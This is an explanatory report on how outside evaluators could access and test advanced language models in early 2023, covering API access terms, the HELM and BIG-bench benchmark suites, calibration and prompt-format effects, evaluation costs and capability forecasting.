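# How Outsiders Could Evaluate Advanced AI Models in Early 2023

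## Which models outsiders could reach in early 2023, and on what terms

Evaluating an AI model means testing what it can do, how it tends to behave and what harm could come of it. Governments took a new interest in such tests after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They cared most about frontier models, the general-purpose models that were among the most capable of their time. The companies that built these models also did most of the testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that in January 2024 developers still mostly evaluated their proprietary models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively.

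An outsider is anyone who evaluates a model without working for its developer, whether at a university, a non-profit, another company or a government ministry. In early 2023, what outsiders could learn depended on which models developers let them use and how much of each model they could see. With the strongest models, they could usually send text and read the reply.

### What a language model does with a prompt

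A language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) describes Google's chatbot Bard in similar terms. It adds that always picking the most probable word would not give very creative replies, so Google allowed some flexibility in the choice. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and an evaluator who asks a question once sees only one of them.

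A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.01. The natural logarithms are about −0.11 and −4.6, and the closer the number is to zero, the likelier the token. Evaluators prefer logarithms because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes tiny. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

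log P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given all the tokens before it. An evaluator can use these numbers to compare two answers even if the model hardly ever writes the second one. Someone who sees only the reply "Paris" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.5.

The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model. In the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted, according to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of the model of that name. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller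 set of examples. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained a model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

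Fine-tuning changes behaviour more than it adds ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from the first stage of training, and that the human-feedback stage did not improve its exam results. The company's safety work, part of which took place in the human-feedback stage, made GPT-4 respond to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. The probability the base model assigned to an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but fine-tuning made the match worse. These effects complicate an outsider's job, since a refusal can mean that the model can't do the task or only that its developer has trained it to decline.

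### Capability, tendency and risk

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the basic reason to evaluate a language model is that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks it can do. Evaluators give the model tasks under set conditions and score its responses.

Some evaluations test whether a model has a capability, meaning whether it can do a task at all. HumanEval, a programming test, gives the model an English description of what some code should do and checks whether the code it writes works. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided the answer was not in its training data, but a failure is weaker evidence because another prompt might have worked. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

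A tendency is what the model usually does, regardless of what it can do. TruthfulQA, for example, measures whether a model repeats misconceptions common on the internet, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

Judging a model's risk requires information about the world as well as test scores. A model that can find security holes in software poses more risk of misuse than one that cannot, but how much more depends on who can use it and what they could already do without it. CSET describes a later study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which set aside up to 3,600 hours of participants' time to test whether language models helped teams plan a biological attack. RAND concluded that the models of the day were not significantly more useful than the internet, which a test of the models' biological knowledge alone could not have shown.

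### What a user could see

Casper and colleagues sort access into types, three of them borrowed from security and software testing:

- Black-box access lets a user send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. The ChatGPT website was a black box.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information. OpenAI's older interface for its GPT-3 models, which could return log-probabilities with the text, is an example.
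- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and allows fine-tuning. Anyone who downloaded BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had this.
- Outside-the-box access, a term the paper introduces, means information about how a developer built and tested a model. When Meta released its OPT models it also published the logbook of the training process.

Products did not always fit the scheme. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a technique for users with white-box access, or with an indirect form of it that lets them run anything on the model without being able to copy it. Yet OpenAI let customers fine-tune some GPT-3 models on its servers but did not give them the weights or a general view of the internals.

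Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models for HELM, Stanford University's benchmark suite, and called them open (GPT-NeoX, for instance), limited-access (OpenAI's davinci) or closed (a 52-billion-parameter model from the company Anthropic). These older labels describe who may use a model, while the access types describe what a user can see. The general public could use ChatGPT, for example, but saw only text, whereas Meta gave LLaMA to approved applicants, who could then study and retrain the model itself.

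### The terms on offer

OpenAI's models were the easiest commercial ones to reach. A year before ChatGPT's release, the company had dropped the waitlist for its GPT-3 API, the interface through which a program sends text to a model on the company's servers (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced ChatGPT in a post dated 30 November 2022 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). It began as a free website, and for three months OpenAI offered no API for it, so outsiders had to test it by typing into a chat window. OpenAI began selling API access on 1 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* identifies the model on sale, gpt-3.5-turbo, as the one used in ChatGPT and lists its price as $0.002 per thousand tokens.

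GPT-4 followed on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could use it at once, up to a cap, but the API had a waitlist. The API cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand reply tokens. A test of 1,000 questions, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 100 in each answer, would have cost about $1.20 on gpt-3.5-turbo and $21 on GPT-4. At OpenAI's default limit of 40,000 tokens a minute, the GPT-4 run would have taken 15 minutes. For a test of this size, the waitlist was a much bigger obstacle than the price. OpenAI invited researchers on alignment or the societal impact of AI to apply for subsidised access, and gave priority to people who contributed tests to Evals, its open-source testing software. The public could not try GPT-4's image input, which OpenAI was preparing with a single partner.

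OpenAI made the GPT-4 API generally available on 6 July 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*, 2023). Access went first to existing customers with a record of successful payments, and new developers were to follow by the end of the month (OpenAI, *GPT-4 API general availability*). More people could now use GPT-4, but they had less access to the model itself than GPT-3's users had been given. OpenAI said its newer chat interface, which by then carried 97% of its GPT traffic, still lacked log-probabilities, and it expected to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only later in the year.

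Outsiders also had no control over how long a model stayed available. At launch, OpenAI promised to support the first version of GPT-4 for three months. In July 2023 it announced that it would shut down a number of older models on 4 January 2024, including text-davinci-002, which Liang and colleagues had found to be the most accurate of the 30 models they tested. After that date, outsiders could no longer repeat those measurements through the API.

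Google restricted access more tightly. Liang and colleagues had not evaluated PaLM, its large language model, though they expected it to be quite accurate. On 14 March, Huffman and Woodward (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, announced an API for selected developers only. It began with an "efficient" model, and other sizes were to follow. Bard opened a week later to people who signed up in the United States and Britain. It ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a different Google model, so someone testing Bard in March learned little about PaLM. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, which ruled out long tests. Google widened access considerably in May. Hsiao (2023), in *What’s ahead for Bard*, announced that Bard would drop its waitlist and move to the newer PaLM 2, and James and Tokumine (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*, offered developers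 in the United States free use of PaLM 2 by API.

Outsiders had to request access to Claude if they wanted to use it directly through Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) presents the model as a product for businesses and nonprofits, with a chat interface and an API for those the company admitted. Tens of thousands joined the waitlist, according to VentureBeat (2023), although anyone could talk to Claude through Poe, Quora's chat app. Anthropic did not open its own chat site to everyone in the United States and Britain until it released Claude 2 (Anthropic, *Claude 2*, 2023).

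Outsiders who wanted to look inside a model had to turn to models such as Meta AI's OPT. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) offered the largest OPT model to researchers on request and released smaller ones without requiring an application. Running the largest took 16 specialised processors. People in government could apply, but Meta AI gave high priority to applicants with earlier publications, a detailed research plan and an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and a civil servant would rarely have had all three. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) also lists government staff as eligible, with access granted case by case for non-commercial research.

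BLOOM had the least demanding terms. Anyone who accepted its licence could use it, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) presents it as a response to the control a few industrial laboratories had over such models. French research agencies had paid for the computing with a grant worth about €3 million. But in late 2022 Liang and colleagues found the open models consistently less accurate than the best models that companies kept private or sold access to through an API.

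The table sets out the terms in force between November 2022 and July 2023, by the date on which each began.

| From | Model | Who could use it | What they got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2021 | GPT-3 family | Developers in supported countries | Text and log-probabilities by API; fine-tuning of some models | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| 3 May 2022 | OPT | Smaller models: open download; 175B: approved researchers | Weights, code, training logbook | Meta AI |
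| 12 July 2022 | BLOOM | Anyone accepting the licence | Weights | Hugging Face, OECD |
| 30 Nov 2022 | ChatGPT | The public, free | Text on a website | The Decoder, OpenAI |
| 24 Feb 2023 | LLaMA, 7B to 65B | Approved researchers, non-commercial | Weights | Meta AI |
| 1 Mar 2023 | ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo | API customers | Text by API | Fortune, OpenAI |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers; API by waitlist | Text | Guzman, OpenAI |
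| 14 Mar 2023 | Claude | On request | Text by chat or API | Anthropic |
| 14 Mar 2023 | PaLM | Selected developers | Text by API | Huffman and Woodward |
| 21 Mar 2023 | Bard (LaMDA) | Sign-up, US and UK | Text on a website | Hsiao and Collins |
| 10 May 2023 | Bard (PaLM 2) | Over 180 countries and territories, no waitlist | Text on a website | Hsiao |
| 11 May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Developers in the US, free preview | Text by API | James and Tokumine |
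| 6 July 2023 | GPT-4 | Existing paying API customers | Text by API | SiliconANGLE, OpenAI |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | Public in US and UK; businesses by API | Text | Anthropic |

### Who the outsiders were

University groups such as the HELM team at Stanford could buy API access like any customer, and Meta favoured them among applicants. Non-profit evaluators were fewer and more specialised. METR, for example, tests whether a model can act on its own, including by copying itself onto a new server. Developers also invited individual experts to test their models. OpenAI engaged more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to attack GPT-4 before its release. These experts had access before anyone else outside the company, but OpenAI chose them and decided what to do with their findings.

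Governments, like universities, could pay to use an API or apply to Meta for access. They wanted their own test results because most existing ones came from companies that were selling the models and could choose what to publish. Governments also had to decide whether a model endangered the public, and developers might not have run the tests needed for that decision.

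## HELM and other broad benchmark suites

A government that wanted its own test results could have started with a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of tests run and scored the same way on many models. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released one such suite, HELM, in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT appeared. Until then, developers had mostly picked their own tests. Liang and colleagues found published results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests for the average model they planned to compare. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no tests in common, so readers could not tell from them which model was more accurate.

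### Choosing the tests

The HELM team first listed what it would ideally test, then picked what it could manage. HELM's basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a kind of text (its genre, who wrote it and when) and a language. For example, one scenario would be answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English. To choose tasks, the team went through the topics of a large 2022 conference on language technology and kept those that ordinary users meet directly: answering questions, ranking search results, summarising, judging whether a review is positive, detecting toxic comments, and other kinds of text classification. It then chose 16 core scenarios, all in English, including nine for question answering.

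The team chose its metrics in a similar way. It collected the qualities that AI conferences list as research topics and sorted them by what an evaluator would need to know to measure them. Privacy requires knowing how the developer built the model, interpretability requires access to the model's internals, security requires knowing about the larger system around the model, and accountability requires knowing about the society that uses it. The team set these aside and kept seven categories that it could measure largely from a model's output.

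| Metric | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers, or the nearest equivalent, such as the overlap between a model's summary and a human one |
| Calibration | How closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the question also appears with typos and similar small changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the question also appears in African American English, or with a change to the race or gender of the people in it |
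| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions men and women or racial groups, and links them to professions |
| Toxicity | Share of replies that an automatic classifier, Perspective API, rates as probably toxic |
| Efficiency | Time to reply and, where developers had published enough detail, the energy and emissions of training |

Liang and colleagues describe their access as black-box, but they assumed that a model would return log-probabilities as well as text, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box access. The team excluded privacy, security and accountability, which a government would care about a great deal, because it could not measure them from outside.

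HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics. Most of the other 14 make no sense. For instance, a model that replies with a single letter writes nothing that could be toxic. HELM also added 26 targeted scenarios to test particular skills and harms more closely, including reasoning, copying copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

### One question from prompt to score

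MMLU, one of HELM's core scenarios, consists of exam-style multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. One of its anatomy questions asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the correct answer is homeostasis.

The software first builds a prompt, which opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five example questions follow, each with its correct answer, and then the real question with its options lettered A to D. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the model supplies the next token. In this method, called few-shot prompting, the examples show the model what kind of reply to give without further training. The team used five examples in every scenario where they would fit.

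The software sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero, so the model always gives its most likely token. The software stops the model after one token and records a 1 if that token is "D" and a 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy is the average over all the anatomy questions. In an example from Liang and colleagues, it is 57.1%.

The software also uses the same question for other metrics. To measure robustness, it makes copies with misspellings or changed capital letters, and gives credit only if the model answers the original and every copy correctly. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and in the illustration it is 55.1%. Fairness is measured the same way, using copies that change the dialect or the people mentioned, and comes to 52.4%. The calibration score uses the log-probability of the model's answer.

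The choice of the five examples could raise or lower a model's score, so the team ran everything three times with different sets of examples, on up to 1,000 questions per scenario. For 24 of the 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst run was below three percentage points. But on one test of questions that people had typed into Google, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376 with one set of examples and 0.636 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

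The team ranked the models by head-to-head win rate. It compared each model with every other model on every core scenario and calculated the share of comparisons that the model won. The margin of a win made no difference. For example, text-davinci-002 beat the runner-up by 81.5% to 81.1% on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and by 62.0% to 36.2% on TruthfulQA, but each result counted as one win.

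### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence closely matches how often it is right. If such a model assigns each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. An office that wanted to send doubtful cases to a human would need a well-calibrated model, because it would have to use the model's confidence to identify those cases.

The team's measure was the expected calibration error, or ECE. The software sorts the model's answers by the probability that the model gave each one, and divides them into bins of equal size. For each bin *i* it works out the average probability, p̂ᵢ, and the share of answers that were correct, âᵢ. If the bin holds nᵢ of the n answers, then:

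ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |p̂ᵢ − âᵢ|

HELM used ten bins, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On the five where it is least confident, it assigns its answers an average probability of 0.5 and gets three right, an accuracy of 0.6. On the other five, it assigns an average probability of 0.9 but again gets three right.

ECE = 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

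The model is slightly underconfident in the first bin and heavily overconfident in the second. Without absolute values, the two errors would partly cancel, giving 0.10 instead of 0.20.

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a model can achieve it without being very useful. For example, a model that always gives a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. No model was more accurate than text-davinci-002 on HellaSwag, but its ECE there was 0.286. Across the models, higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag and better calibration on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Evaluators therefore have to measure calibration separately for each use, and computing ECE requires probabilities that the ChatGPT website did not show.

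### What the team found

The HELM team tested 30 models from 12 organisations in 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. The runs used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, and raised the average share of core scenarios on which a model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second, and Anthropic's model came third with less than a tenth as many parameters. Liang and colleagues attributed the success of the OpenAI and Anthropic models to fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback, which most of the other models lacked. They could not explain much more because, as Bommasani, Liang and Lee point out in *Language Models are Changing AI*, the public did not know how the developers had done this fine-tuning.

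Open models trailed the restricted ones, but on most core scenarios the best open model was within about five points of the best restricted one. The gap was wider in search ranking and in tests that depend on factual knowledge, such as MMLU. A government that studied only downloadable models would therefore have underestimated the restricted ones most on knowledge, which matters for judging whether a model could give someone dangerous information.

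HELM revealed some weaknesses that would have mattered to any public body considering these models. TNLG v2 answered 72.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly, but only 38.9% when the test included typos and similar changes to the text. Most models were little better than chance at detecting toxic comments. The best, text-davinci-002, got 66.8% right, but only 46.3% when the comments were altered to test fairness. Anthropic's model was right about 62.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% of those that mentioned Muslims. A ministry that tested only average accuracy would have missed both text-davinci-002's drop and the gap between religious groups.

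The disinformation test came closest to governments' concerns about misuse. In one half, models wrote headlines supporting a given claim about COVID-19 or climate change, such as that people had made the virus. In the other half, they wrote social media posts meant to turn groups against each other or to influence how members of a religion voted. No automatic score existed for this, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the output of six models, with three raters for each text. On a scale from 1 to 5, text-davinci-002's headlines averaged 4.2 for supporting the claim and 4.4 for looking real. All six models scored above 3 for support. The posts were less successful, with average scores for addressing the right audience between −0.06 and 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1.

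Liang and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on the risk, since a determined propagandist could fine-tune a model or write better prompts. But they acknowledge that crowdworkers are not experts in disinformation and may have overrated the texts. The study is good evidence that models could write plausible headlines on request. It did not test whether the headlines would change anyone's mind or whether using a model would save a propagandist money. Any savings would depend on how much editing the texts needed.

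### The price of a run on GPT-4

Liang and colleagues report that the API charges for the whole study came to $38,001, a small sum for a government, and that the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours. But their listed charges for each model add up to $43,230. The difference is exactly the charge for three of the four models from the Canadian company Cohere, so the published total seems to include only one of them.

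The bill for a single model gives a better idea of what it would have cost to test GPT-4. The davinci runs used about 422 million tokens and cost $8,440, or $0.02 per thousand tokens. If GPT-4 had needed the same number of tokens, its launch prices per thousand tokens would have set these limits:

- all tokens in prompts: 422,000 × $0.03 = $12,660
- all tokens in replies: 422,000 × $0.06 = $25,320

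The GPT-4 run would have cost close to the lower limit, because most of the roughly 700 tokens in an average davinci query were examples and questions. Many replies are only a letter or a few words. If replies made up one token in twenty, the run would have cost about $13,300. The same tokens would have cost $844 on gpt-3.5-turbo. At OpenAI's default rate limit, the GPT-4 run would have taken a little over seven days.

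Staff would have cost far more. A team of 50 people spent a year on HELM, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Even if each person gave it only a tenth of their time, that comes to five person-years of work. The team also had outside support that would not appear on a bill. AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI donated credits for their APIs, Together supplied the computing for the open models, and Google helped to fund the project, although two of its own models were among those tested. The team also paid human raters $5.50 per task, based on California's minimum wage of $15 an hour and twice the 11 minutes that team members took when they tried a task themselves.

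A government could have saved most of the staff time by using HELM's public software instead of building its own. But running someone else's tests also takes skill. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's attempt to run BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors. Its engineers struggled to install the software, could not run all the tests in a reasonable time and found bugs in some of them, so the company gave up on BIG-bench.

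Anthropic had more success with BBQ, a test of social bias that is also part of HELM, though one of its best engineers needed a full week to get it working. Some Anthropic models then got a seemingly good score of zero for bias because they were not answering the questions. This came to light when a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether they were answering at all. An official with only the final scores could not have noticed the problem.

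A government would have avoided some of these difficulties. Anthropic was fitting BIG-bench to its own computer systems, whereas an outsider with an API can let the developer run the model. But bugs and misleading scores affect anyone who uses the tests. For a government, the $13,300 would therefore have been a minor expense compared with the salaries of people who could judge whether the results were valid.

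### Do the same conditions make scores comparable?

The main argument for HELM is that it standardises testing. If every model gets the same questions, examples and instructions, differences in scores should reflect differences between the models. The HELM team's experiments show why some standard was necessary, but they also raise doubts about whether a single standard can be fair.

The most striking case is the largest OPT model, which the team tested on HellaSwag in two ways. The first method put each possible ending in a separate prompt and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. OPT scored 79.1%. The second method listed all the endings in one prompt and asked for a letter. OPT scored 30.2%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The second method also included five examples while the first had none, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

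A common format does not solve the problem, because it changes different models' scores by different amounts. On OpenBookQA, the team compared three ways of asking. The third scores each answer separately, but corrects for how likely the answer is on its own.

| Way of asking | OPT (175B) | Anthropic's 52B model |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with correction | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
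| Together, as in an exam | 30.9% | 69.6% |

With either of the separate methods, the two models look about equally good. With the exam format, Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points. With each model's best method, the lead is 11 points. All three comparisons are standardised or follow a clear rule, but they support different conclusions about the gap between the models.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On the questions typed into Google, one version of the prompt gave Anthropic's model a score of 67.3% but lowered the open model BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%. HELM left commercial models out of these format experiments because of the cost, so it didn't show how much a change of format would have moved the score of text-davinci-002, the top-ranked model.

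Anthropic had a similar complaint about HELM itself. The company trains its Claude models on conversations in a fixed format that labels the human and the assistant, and the models sometimes respond oddly without it. HELM omitted the labels because it had to prompt all models alike, and Anthropic argued that this gave a misleading impression of Claude. The company also found that trivial changes to MMLU, such as writing (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy by about 5%.

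There are good answers to the complaint. Anthropic was selling Claude and stood to gain from test conditions that showed it at its best. Letting each developer choose its format would also bring back the confusion that HELM was meant to end. Anthropic itself warns that MMLU scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because each runs the test in its own way. An earlier Anthropic model had also come third in 2022 with plain prompts. Liang and colleagues chose simple prompts on purpose, to encourage models that respond well to ordinary requests. On that view, a test should show when a model needs particular labels to perform well, because users who leave them out will get worse results.

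These answers defend HELM as a measure of how models respond to one plain way of asking, but a government worried about dangerous abilities needs to know the most that a model can do, which HELM does not measure. A better approach would have been to test each model with both the common prompt and the format its developer recommends, and to publish both scores. Liang and colleagues had already asked developers to state how others should test their models. The OpenBookQA results suggest that the gap between the two scores would often have been large enough to change an official's view of a model.

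### Models and scores out of reach

HELM could include closed models only when their developers agreed. Anthropic and Microsoft gave the team private access to theirs. Google and DeepMind did not, so the ranking has no results for Google's PaLM and LaMDA or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. HELM's first release also came too early to include ChatGPT or GPT-4. It had no tests of extended conversation, which is how most people would soon be using language models. For the models it did test, the team usually could not check whether the training data had contained the test questions, and it had to assume that models behind an API did not change during testing.

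Missing probabilities caused most of the remaining gaps in the core results. The team could not get usable probabilities from T0++, T5, UL2, GLM or YaLM, so it could not score them on HellaSwag or one of the two search-ranking tests, even though all five were open models that anyone could download. AI21's API returned probabilities, but they were wrong when the temperature was zero, so its three models had no calibration scores and no results on either search-ranking test.

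GPT-4 would have posed the same problem on a larger scale, because its API did not yet return log-probabilities. The HELM team measured calibration on 14 of the 16 core scenarios, and an outsider could not have used its method to calculate any of those scores for GPT-4. The search tests would have failed too, because the software ranks web passages by the probability the model assigns to each one answering the query. With only "yes" or "no" answers, dozens of passages would be tied. For multiple-choice questions, only the exam format would have worked. OPT's scores show that this format can badly understate a model's ability, although Anthropic's model, which like GPT-4 had been fine-tuned with human feedback, did best with it. The $13,300 would therefore have bought good data on GPT-4's accuracy and how well it handled typos, but none on its calibration.

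### The EleutherAI harness and OpenAI Evals

Outsiders could also use the Language Model Evaluation Harness, published in 2021 by EleutherAI, the research group behind the open models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It runs many existing datasets from one program. Liang and colleagues class it with suites that score each dataset by a single measure, usually accuracy, without first setting out everything that ought to be tested. The harness suited a government that had downloaded a model and had a few benchmarks in mind, but many of its multiple-choice tests compare the log-probabilities of the possible answers, so they would not have worked on GPT-4 without changes. OpenAI released Evals together with GPT-4. Anyone could use it to write a test, run it on OpenAI's models through the API and offer it to the company, and it included templates in which one model grades another's answers. Evals worked with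 plain text replies and was the easiest way for officials to test GPT-4 on their own questions. Its weakness was a lack of independence, since OpenAI ran the project and also sold the model being tested. A government could have used the software and kept its questions private, but it would then have had no existing results from other companies' models for comparison.

### HELM after 2022

Stanford meant HELM to be a living benchmark that would add new models and tests as they appeared. It offered the results to governments as well as researchers, and Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues list policymakers among the potential users in *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*. But in October 2023 Anthropic reported that HELM could take months to evaluate a new model, which it called understandable for a volunteer effort led by a university. A delay of that length would have been a serious drawback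 in early 2023. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so officials would have been reading about an older model than the one the public was using.

HELM nevertheless grew well beyond its first 30 models. Stanford CRFM's guide to the software, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists later studies that used the software to test models that handle images and audio, and models for medical tasks. The team also replaced older tests with harder ones, such as MMLU-Pro. Stanford CRFM added HELM Arabic on 18 December 2025.

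Less than six months later, on 1 June 2026, HELM entered maintenance mode. Volunteers now fix serious faults when they have time. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the code and existing results stay online, but the team will not add features to the software or evaluations to its public rankings. The policy warns that tests may stop working as companies change their APIs or withdraw models, and it refers users who need active support to other open-source software. A government that had adopted HELM in 2023 would have had three years of use from it before having to pay for the upkeep itself or move to another suite.

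## BIG-bench and the attempt to forecast capabilities

HELM described existing models, but a government also needs some idea of what the next models will be able to do, because writing rules can take longer than training a model. BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, was partly an attempt to predict this. *Beyond the imitation game* (Srivastava, Rastogi et al., 2022) presented the benchmark on 9 June 2022, five months before HELM, with 204 tasks from contributors at 132 institutions. The name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human.

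### An open call for hard tasks

The organisers of BIG-bench collected tasks from the research community and looked for ones that seemed beyond the models of the day, whereas the HELM team started from a list of what it ought to measure. The BIG-bench organisers used ten criteria to select tasks, according to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news report in The Batch. The subjects include linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development. The mix depended on what contributors found interesting, so BIG-bench is a poorer guide than HELM to how a model will do in everyday use. Its strength is in comparing small and large models of the same family.

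Most BIG-bench contributors wrote their task as a JSON file, a structured text file that lists questions with their correct answers. The BIG-bench software turned the list into prompts and scored the replies. The other contributors wrote a short Python program, which could send the model a series of questions, each based on its last reply.

One task is arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit ones. In another, called geometric shapes, the model is given a line of drawing commands in SVG, a format for web graphics, and has to identify the shape they would draw. A person can sketch the lines on paper, but a language model has to work out the shape from the coordinates.

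A team of human experts did all the tasks to provide a baseline. Because tasks have different scoring rules, BIG-bench converts each score to a common scale, on which 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good. For example, if a task has four options per question and its author sets the zero at 25%, the score expected from guessing, a model that gets 40% right scores (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) × 100 = 20. Human experts should come close to 100 on this scale, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), but the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20.

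Running all of BIG-bench was expensive and, as Anthropic's engineers discovered, difficult, so the organisers also offered BIG-bench Lite, a smaller selection that was cheaper to run. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) count 42 tasks in Lite, counting each subtask separately. They asked how well a model's results on a small selection of tasks predict its results on the rest, and found that selections covering more varied tasks did better than Lite. A government short of staff could have run a few dozen tasks and lost little information, provided it chose them for variety.

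### What changed with size

Srivastava and colleagues used BIG-bench to test OpenAI's GPT models, Google's dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and Google's sparse models, which use only some of them. The models ranged from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. They report that larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, but still did poorly compared with the human raters. The different kinds of model performed similarly, though the sparse ones had some advantage.

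Social bias usually increased with model size when the context was ambiguous, so a regulator could not safely assume that a more capable model would also be fairer. BBQ, the bias test that gave Anthropic so much trouble, includes questions with ambiguous contexts. A passage mentions two people without revealing which of them did something, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model names the person who fits the stereotype. BIG-bench also found that a suitable prompt could reduce the bias.

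Scores on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually as models grew. On other tasks, scores stayed flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply, which the team called breakthrough behaviour. These tasks often involved several steps, or a scoring rule that gave no credit for a near miss.

### What small models can predict

Developers usually train small models before large ones. If tests of the small models reliably predicted the abilities of the large ones, a government could learn of a dangerous ability before anyone had built a model that had it.

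One quantity is easy to forecast. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and is the average of the negative log-probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted this curve to the smaller models, where C is the amount of computation and a, b and c are constants:

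L(C) = aCᵇ + c

The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows, and c is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. The forecast was very accurate. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a minister can't tell from it whether a model will be able to write malicious software.

OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the programming test, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only on problems that every smaller model can solve at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It could not predict an ability that the smaller models lacked altogether.

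OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Performance fell with size among OpenAI's smaller models, but GPT-4 did very well.

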